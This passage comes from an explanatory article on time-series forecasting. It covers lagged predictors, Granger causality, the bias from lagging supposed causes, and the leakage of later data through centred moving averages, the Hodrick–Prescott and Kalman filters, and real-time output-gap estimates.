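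### Using an earlier value

The other remedy avoids forecasting the predictor. To forecast fares h months ahead, the modeller relates past fares to the oil price h months before each of them:

yₜ₊ₕ = β₀ + β₁xₜ + ε

If today's oil price is available immediately, the forecaster can use it to make a forecast. Otherwise, the forecaster can use an older price, and how much accuracy is lost depends on how quickly the price's association with the outcome fades over time.

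Forecasting x and using the previous month's x sometimes lead to the same prediction of y. Suppose the best forecast of next month's x, based only on its past values, is 0.8 times its current value. Entering that forecast into y = 0.5x gives 0.4 times the current value. With enough data, a regression of y on the previous month's x would give the same result. A separate forecast of x is therefore worth making only if it uses further information. For example, a forecast of the oil price might use futures prices or news of a planned production cut.

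### Scenarios

A forecaster who cannot predict the oil price can still say what fares would probably be if oil cost $60 a barrel, or $100. *Forecasting with regression* gives the example of a policymaker who compares two scenarios for US consumer spending over the next four quarters. In one, income grows by 1% a quarter and savings by 0.5%, and in the other they fall by the same percentages. Unemployment doesn't change in either scenario. The model then forecasts consumer spending in each quarter under each set of assumptions.

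For a regression with one predictor, an approximate 95% prediction interval is

ŷ ± 1.96σ̂ √(1 + 1/T + (x − x̄)² / ((T − 1)sₓ²))

where ŷ is the predicted outcome, σ̂ is the estimated standard deviation of the model's errors and T is the number of observations. The mean and standard deviation of the predictor in those observations are x̄ and sₓ. The interval widens when x is far from its mean, because a small mistake in the coefficient then matters more. But the formula treats x itself as a known number, so the interval does not allow for the possibility that x will turn out differently.

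In the earlier example with a coefficient of 0.5, and with enough data to ignore errors in the coefficient, the scenario interval is ŷ ± 5.9. If x is itself a forecast whose error has a standard deviation of 6, a 95% interval for y has to be ŷ ± 8.3. If the errors are normally distributed, the narrower interval contains y only about 83% of the time.

The narrow interval is correct for predicting y if x takes a given value. It is misleading when someone presents the most likely scenario as an ordinary forecast. A reader could also mistake the scenario for a causal claim about what would happen if the government raised incomes by 1%.

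### Advertising budgets

A coincident predictor can be valuable when the firm controls it, as the monthly advertising data in *Causal models and predictors* show. Sales moved closely with the same month's advertising but had no correlation with the previous or next month's.

The textbook compares two ways of forecasting sales from September 2020 to August 2021, one month at a time. The first is a regression on the same month's advertising, which initially gave

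Sales = 4,241 + 48.77 × Advertising

The other is exponential smoothing, which forecasts sales from an average of past sales that gives recent months more weight. In the textbook, both were refitted each month using all the data up to that point.

| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Regression on the same month's advertising | 1,954 |
| The same regression with seasonal effects | 2,590 |
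| Average of the first regression and exponential smoothing | 2,861 |
| Exponential smoothing | 4,810 |

Knowing the month's advertising reduced the average error by almost 60%. Adding seasonal effects made the forecasts worse, and so did averaging the regression with exponential smoothing, even though averaging often helps.

The comparison assumes that the firm knows each month's advertising before the month begins. Many firms set their budgets in advance, and if this one kept to its budget, the test was realistic. If it adjusted its spending during the month, the regression's forecasts were ex-post and the comparison overstates the gain.

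If the firm did not know its advertising budget in advance, it would lose almost all of the improvement, because neither of Shmueli's remedies would help much. An earlier value would be useless, and forecasting advertising from its own past would probably fail too. Sales are uncorrelated with the previous month's advertising, so if advertising affects only the same month's sales, one month's spending barely predicts the next month's.

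A firm cannot know future weather from its own plans. *Causal models and predictors* warns against testing a sales model with the weather that actually occurred, since a forecaster would have had only a weather forecast. It recommends that modellers start with predictors whose values they know in advance, then consider those they would have to forecast.

### Future inputs in current forecasting models

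Some recent forecasting systems build this distinction into their inputs. Chronos-2, which Amazon researchers released in October 2025, can forecast a new series without further training because it was trained on many others. Users can give it inputs with known future values, such as holidays and planned promotions, and inputs with only past values, such as the number of customers who visited a shop. The model treats the future values of the second kind as missing.

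In 2025, researchers at Amazon published fev-bench, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks. Forty-six of them include additional inputs, and the task definitions specify which of these inputs the model may use from the period it is forecasting. Chronos-2's developers report that it beat other pretrained models by a wide margin on tasks with additional inputs. Many of those models could not use the inputs, so part of the margin comes from Chronos-2 having more information rather than forecasting better from the same data.

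If a dataset labels temperatures as known in advance when they were actually measured later, every model tested on that dataset produces ex-post forecasts. A widely used dataset of German electricity prices avoids this problem by supplying forecasts of demand and of wind and solar power that grid operators published before the day whose prices are being predicted. A model trained on such forecasts also weights them according to how reliable they have been, as a regression of y on past forecasts of x does.

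### Estimating the present

A coincident predictor is also usable if its value is published before the outcome's. Suppose the predictor is published one month after the month it describes, and the outcome three months after. For two months, a forecaster can use the predictor to estimate an outcome that has already occurred but hasn't been published yet.

In nowcasting, economists estimate an outcome from other data for the same period. The US government normally publishes its first estimate of a quarter's GDP about four weeks after the quarter ends. By then it has released monthly figures for employment, retail sales and industrial production. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta uses such releases in a model called GDPNow, which updates its estimate of growth in the current quarter several times a month.

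Early in the quarter, most of the monthly figures are missing and the model has to forecast them. As the real figures come out, they replace those forecasts, and the nowcast usually becomes more accurate. In the example with a coefficient of 0.5, the mean squared error would fall from 34 to 18 when a decent forecast of x became available, and then to 9 when x itself was available.

### Google Flu Trends

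Data on internet searches are available sooner than almost any official figure. *Causal models and predictors* cites a study in which data on Google searches improved forecasts of consumer spending. The most famous attempt to use searches this way was Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but its figures take a week or two to appear. Google's researchers compared 50 million common search terms with the CDC's past figures and chose 45 terms that tracked them closely. People search for symptoms because they or their relatives are ill, so the searches were effects of the flu. Search data were available almost immediately, so they could legitimately be used to predict the current week's figure.

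Google Flu Trends still missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and in the winter of 2012–13 it estimated more than twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as the CDC later reported. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) found that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

They suggested two main reasons. With so many search terms and relatively few weeks of flu data, some terms were bound to match by chance or because they followed the same seasons. Google had also changed its search engine, for example by suggesting related searches, which altered how often people used particular terms. The association between searches and illness therefore changed, even though the searches were still available in time.

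Lazer and colleagues compared Google's estimates with a simple model based on the season and on CDC figures that had already come out, typically about two weeks late:

| Basis of the estimate | Mean absolute error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Earlier CDC figures and the season | 0.311 |
| Both combined | 0.232 |

The searches contained useful information, since combining them with the CDC's figures gave the best estimates. But on its own, Google's measure of the current week was less accurate than a model using flu figures from about two weeks earlier.

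## Lagged variables

The simple model that beat Google Flu Trends used only the season and lagged variables, which are values from earlier periods.

To forecast h periods ahead, a modeller pairs each past outcome with predictor values from h periods earlier, as in the airfare example. The lag is longer for values that are published late, so that the forecast needs only values that are already known.

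The slides from Delphi use this method to forecast COVID-19 deaths in California. Up to March 2021, the correlation between cases and deaths 28 days later was above 0.95. The slides also compare a model that uses only the current death rate with one that adds the current case rate:

| Days ahead | Mean absolute error, deaths only | Mean absolute error, deaths and cases |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.130 | 0.097 |
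| 14 | 0.130 | 0.063 |
| 21 | 0.170 | 0.049 |
| 28 | 0.165 | 0.048 |

The model that included cases forecast better at longer horizons, although forecasts usually get worse as the horizon grows. People who die of COVID-19 usually die some weeks after testing positive, so today's cases are a better guide to deaths next month than to deaths next week. The comparison used data as they stood in October 2024, and a forecaster in 2021 would probably have had larger errors.

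### Direct and repeated forecasts

Delphi uses direct forecasting, which needs a separate equation for each horizon. The alternative, called iterated or recursive forecasting, is to fit one equation for the next period and apply it repeatedly, entering each forecast as if it were data. If the equation includes other predictors, the forecaster has to forecast those as well, because their values are known only for the first step.

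Applying a one-step forecast repeatedly magnifies any error in its coefficient. If the best forecast of next month's value is 0.95 times this month's, the best forecast for a year ahead is 0.95¹², or 0.54, times this month's value. A modeller who estimates the coefficient as 0.93 will get 0.42 instead, so an error of 2% in the coefficient becomes an error of more than 20% in the forecast. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) points out that a daily model has to repeat the step 365 times to forecast a year ahead, while a monthly model repeats it only 12 times.

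Direct forecasting avoids this compounding, but its coefficients are usually estimated less precisely. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, explain that iterated forecasts make better use of the data if the one-step equation is correct, while direct forecasts are less affected if it is wrong.

Suppose each month's value is 0.5 times the value two months earlier, plus noise. Neighbouring months are then uncorrelated, so a one-step equation with a single lag has a coefficient of zero, and repeating it gives the average every time. A direct regression on the value two months earlier has a coefficient of 0.5 and reduces the mean squared error by a quarter. But adding a second lag to the one-step equation and repeating it would give the same forecast as the direct regression.

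Marcellino and colleagues compared the two methods on 170 monthly series for the US economy, making most of their forecasts for the years from 1979 to 2002. The table shows the average ratio of the direct forecast's mean squared error to the iterated forecast's, so a number below 1 favours direct forecasting:

| Series | Lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
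| Prices, wages and money | 4 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Prices, wages and money | 12 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| All others | 4 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| All others | 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

Direct forecasts had a clear advantage only for prices, wages and money, and only when the equations had four lags. These series seem to depend on values from further back than that. With twelve lags the advantage disappeared, as it does in the two-month example.

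Green, Day and colleagues (2025) prove in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* that for any direct two-step linear equation with two lags, some one-step equation gives the same forecasts when applied twice. They conclude that iterated linear forecasts have no inherent extra bias. However, a modeller who fits the one-step equation by ordinary regression may not find the one that matches. In the two-month example, a single-lag coefficient of about 0.71 would give 0.5 when applied twice, but the regression gives zero. Some forecasters therefore choose the one-step coefficients that make the iterated forecasts most accurate, as described in *Forecasting* (2020).

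For neural networks, the debate between direct and iterated forecasting seems less settled than *DSTNet* (2026) suggests in describing it as decided years ago in favour of direct forecasting. When Green and colleagues trained small networks to forecast two steps ahead on a standard dataset, the iterated forecasts had lower average errors, though they varied more between training runs. *To See Far, Look Close* (2026) combines the methods by forecasting a block of periods directly and then using that block to forecast the next. A modeller can usually choose between the methods by trying both on past data.

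### Lagged, lagging and delayed

A variable is lagged when the modeller pairs its value from an earlier period with a later outcome. March's oil price is a lagged variable in an equation for June's airfares, whether or not it affects them.

A lagging indicator is a series that tends to change direction after the outcome of interest does. The average length of unemployment, for example, often keeps rising for months after the economy has begun to recover.

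A delayed causal effect occurs some time after its cause. *Causal models and predictors* gives the example of customers who stock up during a promotion and therefore buy less the following week.

Lagged variables, lagging indicators and delayed effects are different things, and none implies the others. The average length of unemployment is a lagging indicator, but it becomes a lagged variable when a forecaster uses last month's figure to predict next month's consumer spending. The oil price can be a lagged variable in a model of air fares even if airlines change their fares on the same day the oil price changes.

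*Causal models and predictors* uses "lagging" and "lagged" interchangeably, in yet another sense, to describe a later event. Next week's promotion, for example, would have a negative lag in an equation for today's sales.

A leading indicator tends to change direction before the outcome does. The textbook's examples include housing starts, which lead roof construction, and calls to a clinical helpline, which lead demand for emergency care by a few hours. The calls don't cause the emergencies, but a hospital can use them to plan.

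A leading indicator is useful only if its lead covers both the forecast horizon and the publication delay. If the hospital receives the number of calls only the next morning, a lead of three hours is worthless. The indicator also has to improve on forecasts made from the outcome's own past values, as cases did for deaths in California. Its lead should be fairly steady too. If housing starts sometimes lead roofing by two months and sometimes by eight, a builder will know that work is coming but not when to hire roofers.

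### What a lag costs

The example from the previous section can show how much accuracy a forecaster loses by using an old value of the predictor. The outcome is y = 0.5x + e, where x has a standard deviation of 10 and e has a standard deviation of 3. Suppose also that values of x one period apart have a correlation of 0.8, and that the correlation falls geometrically to 0.64 after two periods and 0.51 after three.

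If the latest available x is L periods older than the outcome, the best linear forecast of the current x is 0.8ᴸ times that value. The part of x that this forecast misses has a variance of 100 × (1 − 0.64ᴸ), since 0.64 is the square of 0.8. Half of the missed part goes into y, which multiplies its variance by 0.25, so the mean squared error is

9 + 25 × (1 − 0.64ᴸ)

| Age of x in periods (L) | Best coefficient | Mean squared error |
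|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 23.8 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 27.4 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 32.3 |
| No x at all | | 34.0 |

The first period of lag reduces the forecast's accuracy the most. With a value of x that is six periods old, the forecast is only slightly better than one that ignores x.

If x comes out two months late, a forecast one month ahead has to use a value of x from three months before the outcome, and the forecast error is 27.4. If the statistical agency published x a month sooner, the error would fall to 23.8 without any change to the model.

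As before, forecasting x from its own past and entering the forecast into the original equation gives the same answer as the direct regression, whose coefficient would also be 0.5 × 0.8ᴸ. This is true even if the forecaster predicts x one period at a time, though the two estimates would differ a little in a small sample.

This loss of accuracy arises because x affects y immediately. If the effect took three periods, a forecaster looking three periods ahead would already know the value of x they need, and the mean squared error would be 9. At six periods ahead it would be 27.4. A delayed effect lets the forecaster observe x before y responds, which is why cases were so useful for forecasting deaths several weeks ahead.

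### Lagging a cause to rule out reverse causation

Researchers who want to explain an outcome often lag the supposed cause for a different reason, which is to rule out reverse causation.

*Lagged Explanatory Variables and the Estimation of Causal Effect* (Bellemare, Masaki and Pepinsky, 2017) found that 77 articles published in eight leading political science journals in 2014 lagged an explanatory variable. In 54 of them, the researchers lagged the variable to deal with endogeneity or gave no reason.

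The earlier insurance example shows why this can fail. People chose their cover according to that year's consultations (X = Y + V), which produced a false effect of 0.5. Now suppose that consultations have a correlation of 0.8 from one year to the next, because many illnesses last. Regressing this year's consultations on last year's cover gives

0.8 × Var(Y) / (Var(Y) + Var(V)) = 0.4

The lag removes only a fifth of the false effect, because people who saw the doctor often last year bought more cover then and still see the doctor often.

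Reed (2015), in *On the Practice of Lagging Variables to Avoid Simultaneity*, shows that lagging does not solve the problem when two variables determine each other. The estimate stays wrong however large the sample, and significance tests are invalid. Reed suggests using the lagged value as an instrument instead, meaning a variable that is associated with the supposed cause and has no other connection with the outcome. The researcher then estimates the effect by dividing the instrument's association with the outcome by its association with the cause.

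Reed warns that this works only if the lagged value does not belong in the equation for the outcome. It can also fail when the outcome persists from year to year. If V in one year is unrelated to V in the next, last year's cover has the same covariance with this year's consultations as with this year's cover, 0.8 × Var(Y). The estimate is therefore 1, twice the false effect the researcher would have found by ignoring the problem.

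### Confounders that persist

Bellemare and colleagues concentrate on unobserved confounders. In their model, X is the supposed cause, Y is the outcome and U is the confounder:

Yₜ = βXₜ + δUₜ + ε

Xₜ = ρXₜ₋₁ + κUₜ + η

Uₜ = φUₜ₋₁ + ν

The effect that the researcher wants to know is β. The confounder affects Y by δ and X by κ, while ρ and φ measure how strongly X and U persist from one period to the next. In a large sample, regressing Y on the previous period's X gives

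βρ + φκ(βκ + δ)Var(U) / ((1 − φρ)Var(X))

The first term is the true effect, diluted because only part of the earlier X carries over into the current X. Researchers who lag a variable usually hope to estimate this term, which would at least be a conservative estimate of the effect. The second term is bias, which disappears if the confounder U doesn't persist (φ = 0). If U does persist, last period's U affects both last period's X and, through the current U, this period's Y.

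The following values come from the formulas when φ is 0.8, κ and ρ are 0.5, δ is 1, and η and ν have a variance of 1:

| True effect (β) | Estimate from current X | Estimate from earlier X | Diluted true effect (βρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 2.66 | 2.06 | 1.00 |

The 2.06 looks almost perfect, but only because the dilution and the bias happen to cancel out. With different persistence they would not.

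Bellemare and colleagues simulated panels of 100 units over 50 periods, varying the strength of confounding (κ) and persistence (φ). When the true effect was 2 and κ was 0.5, lagging produced larger errors than ignoring the confounder once φ exceeded 0.5. When κ was 2, this happened once φ exceeded about 0.25. They measured the lagged estimate's error against the diluted effect.

Those thresholds follow from the formula, in which the bias from lagging is φ(1 + βκ/δ) times the bias from using the current X. Lagging therefore always reduces the bias when the true effect is zero, because the ratio is then φ, but it can increase the bias when the true effect is large.

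A smaller bias may not help a researcher who only checks for statistical significance. In the simulations where the true effect was zero, lagging still led to a false positive almost every time unless the confounder had little persistence. In further simulations where X did take one period to affect Y, the lagged estimates were still biased, even when the regression included the previous period's outcome.

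A forecaster would not object to the coefficient of 0.53 in the first row of the table. The earlier value of X provides information about an unobserved confounder, and the coefficient gives that earlier value the right weight for predicting Y.

### When lagging is defensible

When there are unobserved confounders, lagging the supposed cause helps estimate its effect only if the confounders don't persist over time and the supposed cause does. Even then, the estimate is a diluted version of the effect. Researchers can't directly test whether the confounders persist because they don't observe them.

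Bellemare and colleagues discuss a study of whether countries are more likely to outlaw human trafficking after a US government report names them. Activists might influence both the report and a country's laws. The lag would help only if countries named one year were more likely to be named the next, but activist pressure in one year was unrelated to pressure in the next, and that combination seems unlikely.

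Lagging is easier to defend when the researcher has measured all the important confounders. If the cause acts only after one period and there is no reverse causation, its earlier value is the right variable. The lag can also work when the outcome affects the cause within the same period, as long as the outcome doesn't persist for other reasons. If the cause instead acts within the period, and the outcome affects it but doesn't persist, Bellemare and colleagues still accept the lag, but they note that it doesn't identify the size of the effect.

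Bellemare and colleagues also discuss a study of whether access to media makes civil war less likely. War might reduce access to media, so the researcher lagged access by a year. Bellemare and colleagues say this is valid if war affects access only in the same year and access affects war only a year later. They suggest testing this by checking whether war is associated with access in the same year, after controlling for access the year before. But war could produce that association by damaging the media in the same year, which the assumption allows, so the test could reject the assumption even when it is true.

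### Granger causality

In the insurance example, the researcher could remove the false effect by adding last year's consultations to the regression. If those consultations contain all the useful information about this year's consultations, last year's cover adds nothing to the prediction.

The economist Clive Granger proposed a test based on this kind of comparison in 1969. It asks whether past values of x improve a forecast of y that already uses y's own past:

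yₜ₊₁ = a + b₁yₜ + b₂yₜ₋₁ + … + c₁xₜ + c₂xₜ₋₁ + … + ε

A variable x "Granger-causes" y if past values of x improve a forecast of y based on y's own past. Later versions, such as the one in *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (2025), also include past values of every other observed series.

Researchers usually use the same data to fit the equation and to test whether the c coefficients are zero. According to *An Out of Sample Test for Granger Causality*, Granger favoured comparing how well the models with and without x predict one step ahead. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980), in *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, made such a comparison on data not used to fit the models. They could not reject the hypothesis that advertising has no effect on total consumer spending, but found some evidence that spending affects advertising.

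The out-of-sample version is an excellent way for a forecaster to test a leading indicator, provided that it uses the data available at the time. As a test of causation, it can give the wrong answer in several ways.

A lagged variable can predict an outcome without causing it when the two share a common cause. A falling barometer predicts storms, for example, because air pressure affects both. Adding air pressure to the equation would solve the problem, if someone had recorded it. *A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence* (2019) proposes a modified test for cases where the common cause was not recorded, but any such correction depends on assumptions about how that cause acts.

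The test can also give misleading results when people anticipate events. If investors expect a company's profits to rise, they buy its shares and push up the price. Adding the share price to a forecast based on past profits may then improve the forecast. The price rise comes before the profits, but it need not have contributed to them.

Time intervals that are too coarse can even make the effect appear to cause its cause. Suppose a firm's advertising has a correlation of 0.8 from one week to the next, fading geometrically, and each week's sales equal the previous week's advertising. Sales have no influence on advertising. If the researcher has only two-week totals, the best forecast of the next total for advertising, using the latest totals for both, is

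1.06 × advertising − 0.38 × sales

Sales improve this forecast because they help show when the advertising took place. The sales total reflects advertising from one week earlier, so for a given advertising total, lower sales suggest that more of the advertising came in the second week and is likely to stay high. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that poor sales make the firm advertise more.

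*Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) examined this problem by simulating series in which x affected y, then skipping observations or averaging them over several periods. Two modified tests were more reliable than the standard Granger test and did not find false causes. One of them compares the strength of Granger causality from x to y with its strength from y to x.

Long intervals between measurements can also hide a real effect. *Inferring causation from time series in Earth system sciences* notes that Granger causality covers only lagged effects. In the monthly data from *Causal models and predictors*, sales varied only with advertising in the same month. If advertising raises sales within days, a Granger test on the monthly data would probably miss the effect. *A new Granger causality measure* calls Granger causality a necessary condition for true causality,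 but that can be true only if measurements are frequent enough to separate the cause from its effect.

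## Centred moving averages and other smoothing that uses later data

Lagging a variable does not make it safe for forecasting if its values already include later data. Modellers often introduce later data when they smooth a series, replacing each value with an average of the values around it to reduce noise.

A centred moving average reaches m periods before and after the period it describes, so it has k = 2m + 1 terms:

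Cₜ = (yₜ₋ₘ + … + yₜ + … + yₜ₊ₘ) / k

A trailing moving average uses only the current period and the k − 1 periods before it:

Tₜ = (yₜ₋ₖ₊₁ + … + yₜ) / k

Suppose it is the end of July and a shop calculates both averages of its monthly sales, with three terms each:

| Month | Sales | Centred average | Trailing average |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 12 | needs December | needs November and December |
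| February | 15 | 12 | needs December |
| March | 9 | 14 | 12 |
| April | 18 | 14 | 14 |
| May | 15 | 18 | 14 |
| June | 21 | 16 | 18 |
| July | 12 | needs August | 16 |

The shop cannot calculate the centred average for July until it knows August's sales. If the window extends m periods on each side, the latest m periods have no centred average. Some software fills this gap by averaging whatever values the window still contains. For July, it would average June and July to get 16.5. This figure looks as complete as the others but will change when August's sales come in.

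The two columns contain the same numbers one month apart. A trailing average is the centred average dated m periods later, so Tₜ = Cₜ₋ₘ.

### False skill

A centred average can appear to predict a series that nobody can predict. Suppose the values of y are independent of one another and all have variance σ². The centred average contains yₜ with a weight of 1/k, so the covariance between them is σ²/k. The variance of an average of k independent values is also σ²/k. The squared correlation is therefore

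(σ²/k)² / (σ² × σ²/k) = 1/k

If sales are random from month to month, a centred average still explains part of the variation in every value in its window, including those after period t. The share is one third for three terms and one fifth for five. A modeller who tests this month's three-term centred average as a predictor of next month's sales will therefore seem to explain a third of their variation. An average of sales up to this month has no correlation with next month's sales, because it does not include them.

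The false skill can be much greater if the model also includes the original values. With three terms,

yₜ₊₁ = 3Cₜ − yₜ − yₜ₋₁

In the table, March's centred average and the sales for February and March give 3 × 14 − 9 − 15 = 18, which is April's sales. A regression with these three predictors would fit perfectly. A wider window lowers the correlation between the average and next month's sales, which makes the problem harder to notice. The same subtraction still works whenever the model has all the other values in the window.

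*Controlling Leaks*, an article on Statistics.com, describes a case from the data-mining consultant John Elder. A client had a proprietary model that correctly predicted the direction of market movements 70% of the time. After a long investigation, Elder found that the model was only a three-day average centred on today, so it included tomorrow's price.

An accuracy of about 70% is roughly what such an average should achieve. The three-day average is above today's price when tomorrow's change is greater than today's. If daily changes are independent and equally likely to be up or down by any given amount, comparing the average with today's price gives the correct direction for tomorrow 75% of the time. The comparison would have been right every time if the average had left out yesterday's price, because the average of today's and tomorrow's prices is above today's exactly when the price rises.

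### When a forecaster can use a centred average

A centred average is still usable in forecasting if the forecaster waits for it. The last value in the window comes m periods after the period described, so the basic lag rule becomes

L ≥ h + d + m

Suppose a firm forecasts June's sales at the end of March, using a five-month centred average of a series that comes out one month late. Then h is 3, d is 1 and m is 2, so the lag must be at least six months. The latest usable average is December's, which covers October to February. This equals February's five-month trailing average, so centring adds no information to the forecast.

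A trailing average can be calculated as soon as the latest figure is published, but it describes an earlier period than its date suggests. The terms in a k-period trailing average are on average (k − 1)/2 periods old. If sales rise by 10 units a month, a five-month trailing average is 20 units below the latest month's sales. A regression can allow for a steady gap like this, but the average will keep rising for a while after sales start to fall. A shorter window reduces the delay but removes less noise.

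Smoothing the outcome as well can make a forecast look better than it is, even without leakage. If the target is next month's three-term centred average, this month's sales are one of the three values averaged. They can explain a third of the variation in the target even when next month's sales are completely unpredictable. This target is fine if the user wants to know the average, but accuracy in predicting it is little evidence of how well the model forecasts sales.

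### Smoothed causes

A centred average is usually better for describing the past. It puts peaks and troughs close to when they occurred, while a trailing average puts them too late. A historian plotting a country's birth rate has no reason to ignore the years after each point.

A causal model is different if the outcome may have influenced those later values. Suppose a firm bases each month's advertising on the previous month's sales, so that xₜ₊₁ = yₜ + v, and that advertising has no effect on sales. Sales and v are independent of each other and from month to month, and both have variance 1. Regressing sales on the same month's advertising correctly gives a coefficient of zero.

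Suppose the researcher first smooths advertising with a three-month centred average. The average includes next month's advertising, which depends on this month's sales, so the average has a covariance of 1/3 with this month's sales. Its variance is 2/3. The smoothing therefore produces a coefficient of 1/2, even though advertising has no effect on sales. A trailing average would give a coefficient of zero here, because none of its terms comes after the outcome.

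Later values can help to measure a cause if the outcome did not affect them, which is the same condition that applied to measuring a cause late. For example, someone studying whether long-term poverty damages health might have a noisy measure of each person's income each year. Income in the years after an illness can help to show how poor the person was before it, but only if the illness did not reduce their earnings.

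### Seasonal adjustment and statistical filters

Many standard methods use later data without looking like moving averages. Statistical agencies adjust monthly figures for the season by estimating how much each month usually differs from the rest of the year, and widely used programs do this with centred averages over neighbouring months and years. Because the latest months have no later data to average, the programs usually extend the series with forecasts. As real figures replace those forecasts, the adjusted values for past months change, even if the agency has not revised the original data. A forecaster who downloads today's adjusted series and cuts it off at an earlier date therefore still uses some information from after that date.

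Economists often separate a series into a trend and a cycle with the Hodrick–Prescott filter. It chooses the trend g that minimises

Σ(yₜ − gₜ)² + λ Σ[(gₜ − gₜ₋₁) − (gₜ₋₁ − gₜ₋₂)]²

The first sum penalises a trend that is far from the data, and the second penalises changes in the trend's slope. With λ = 0, the trend is the series itself, and with a very large λ it is a straight line. Economists usually set λ to 1,600 for quarterly data. The whole trend is fitted at once, so its value in any quarter depends on every observation, including all the later ones.

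*Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter* (Hamilton, 2018) applies the filter, which uses later data, to share prices and consumer spending. Quarterly changes in either series are hard to predict from its own past. After filtering, the cyclical part of each series is highly predictable from its own past values and from those of the other. The filter creates these patterns, giving the series what Hamilton calls an "artificial ability" to predict the future.

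To avoid using later data, the researcher can run a one-sided version of the filter, which is fitted separately for each date on the observations up to then, and keep the last value of each trend. For share prices, the usual version shows an almost flat trend through the 2000s, with the crash of 2008 as a temporary fall below it. In the one-sided version, the trend itself falls, because the data up to early 2009 do not include the recovery that followed. Hamilton warns that the method makes even the one-sided trend and cycle change in predictable ways.

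Hamilton's alternative regresses each quarter's value on the four latest values available two years earlier and treats the error as the cycle. Moura (2022) replies in *Why you should never use the Hodrick-Prescott filter: comment* that this method also creates patterns of its own and that its trend lags the data by construction. The lag seems hard to avoid for any method that uses only past values. A forecaster who uses Hamilton's method has to re-estimate the regression at each forecast origin, because coefficients fitted to the full series depend on later data.

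The Kalman filter and the Kalman smoother both estimate something unobserved, such as the underlying level of demand, from noisy measurements. The filter's estimate for a period is one-sided because it uses only measurements up to that period, while the smoother's is two-sided because it uses the entire series. For the model behind the Hodrick–Prescott trend, the smoother gives the usual version of the trend and the filter gives the one-sided version.

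Suppose the underlying level changes each period by a random amount with variance 1, and each measurement has an error with variance 2. Once the filter has run for a while, its estimate is the average of the newest measurement and its own previous estimate. In the middle of a long series, the smoother gives a weight of 1/3 to the current measurement, 1/6 to each of its neighbours, 1/12 to each of the next ones out, and so on.

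| Method | Weight on later measurements | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 0 | 1.00 |
| Kalman smoother | 1/3 | 0.67 |

The smoother estimates past levels more accurately because it also uses later measurements. At the last period there are no later measurements, so its estimate is the same as one that uses only the data up to that period. A model tested with smoothed values therefore has better inputs than it can have when someone uses it.

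### Estimates of the output gap

The output gap is the difference between what an economy produces and its trend or potential level. Central banks use it to set interest rates, so they need an estimate for the latest quarter, when a two-sided method has no later data to use. Orphanides and van Norden (2002), in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time*, measured how much US estimates for 1966 to 1997 later changed.

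They calculated each quarter's gap in three ways. The real-time estimate used the data as published at the time. The "quasi-real" estimate used the same quarters, but with the figures as they stood in early 2000. The final estimate used those revised figures for all quarters, including the later ones. The first two estimates differ because of data revisions, and the last two differ because the final estimate also uses later quarters.

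The table gives the typical size of each difference (the root mean square) as a percentage of output, for four of their eight methods:

| Method | Total change | From later quarters | From data revisions | Real-time and final gaps had opposite signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodrick–Prescott filter | 1.83 | 1.60 | 0.66 | 41% |
| Straight-line trend | 5.12 | 4.34 | 1.44 | 49% |
| Straight line with a break in 1973 | 1.78 | 1.51 | 1.10 | 22% |
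| Quadratic trend | 2.91 | 2.63 | 1.06 | 35% |

For all four methods, data from later quarters mattered more than revisions to earlier data. With the Hodrick–Prescott filter, the total change was larger than the standard deviation of the final gap (1.65). The correlation between the real-time and final gaps was 0.49. Using revised data in place of the original figures raised it only to 0.55, so more accurate initial figures would have helped very little.

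Real-time and final estimates can be highly correlated and still differ greatly. With the straight-line trend, the real-time and final gaps had a correlation of 0.89 but opposite signs almost half the time. Growth slowed over the period, so later data kept lowering the estimated trend, which raised the gaps by nearly 5 percentage points on average. At the bottom of the 1975 recession, the real-time estimate put output far below trend, but the final estimate put it roughly on trend.

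The errors were also large around business-cycle peaks, when policymakers most needed a good estimate. There, the Hodrick–Prescott filter underestimated the gap by an average of 2.4 percentage points in real time. When the data stop at the top of a boom, the filter attributes part of the boom to a higher trend, and only data from the following recession correct this.

The Harvey–Clark model, one of the other methods, allows a direct comparison of the Kalman filter with the smoother. Using the same revised data and model parameters for both, Orphanides and van Norden found a typical difference of 1.44 percentage points. Estimating the parameters from earlier quarters alone added 0.37 points and data revisions added 0.66, so most of the error came from the lack of later data.

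*Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?* reasonably argues that an inaccurate estimate can still be informative if it comes with a realistic range. However, the ranges were not always realistic. The Harvey–Clark model's estimates later changed by about as much as its stated uncertainty implied, but those of two other models changed by significantly more than theirs implied.

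Final estimates of the gap also make it look more useful for forecasting. Orphanides and van Norden, in *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates*, found that many final estimates seemed quite useful for predicting inflation, but forecasts using real-time estimates from the same methods did not perform nearly as well. The final estimate may still be better for explaining past inflation, because it may more accurately measure how far output was from its potential. Explaining why a central bank raised interest rates requires the real-time estimate, because that is what the bank could respond to.

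### Decomposing a series before splitting it

Forecasters of river flow, wind and electricity demand often decompose a series into several simpler ones before fitting a model. Wavelet transforms and variational mode decomposition are two popular ways to do this. One component might contain the slow trend, another the weekly cycle and a third the fastest fluctuations. They then forecast from these components, sometimes by forecasting each one separately and adding up the results.

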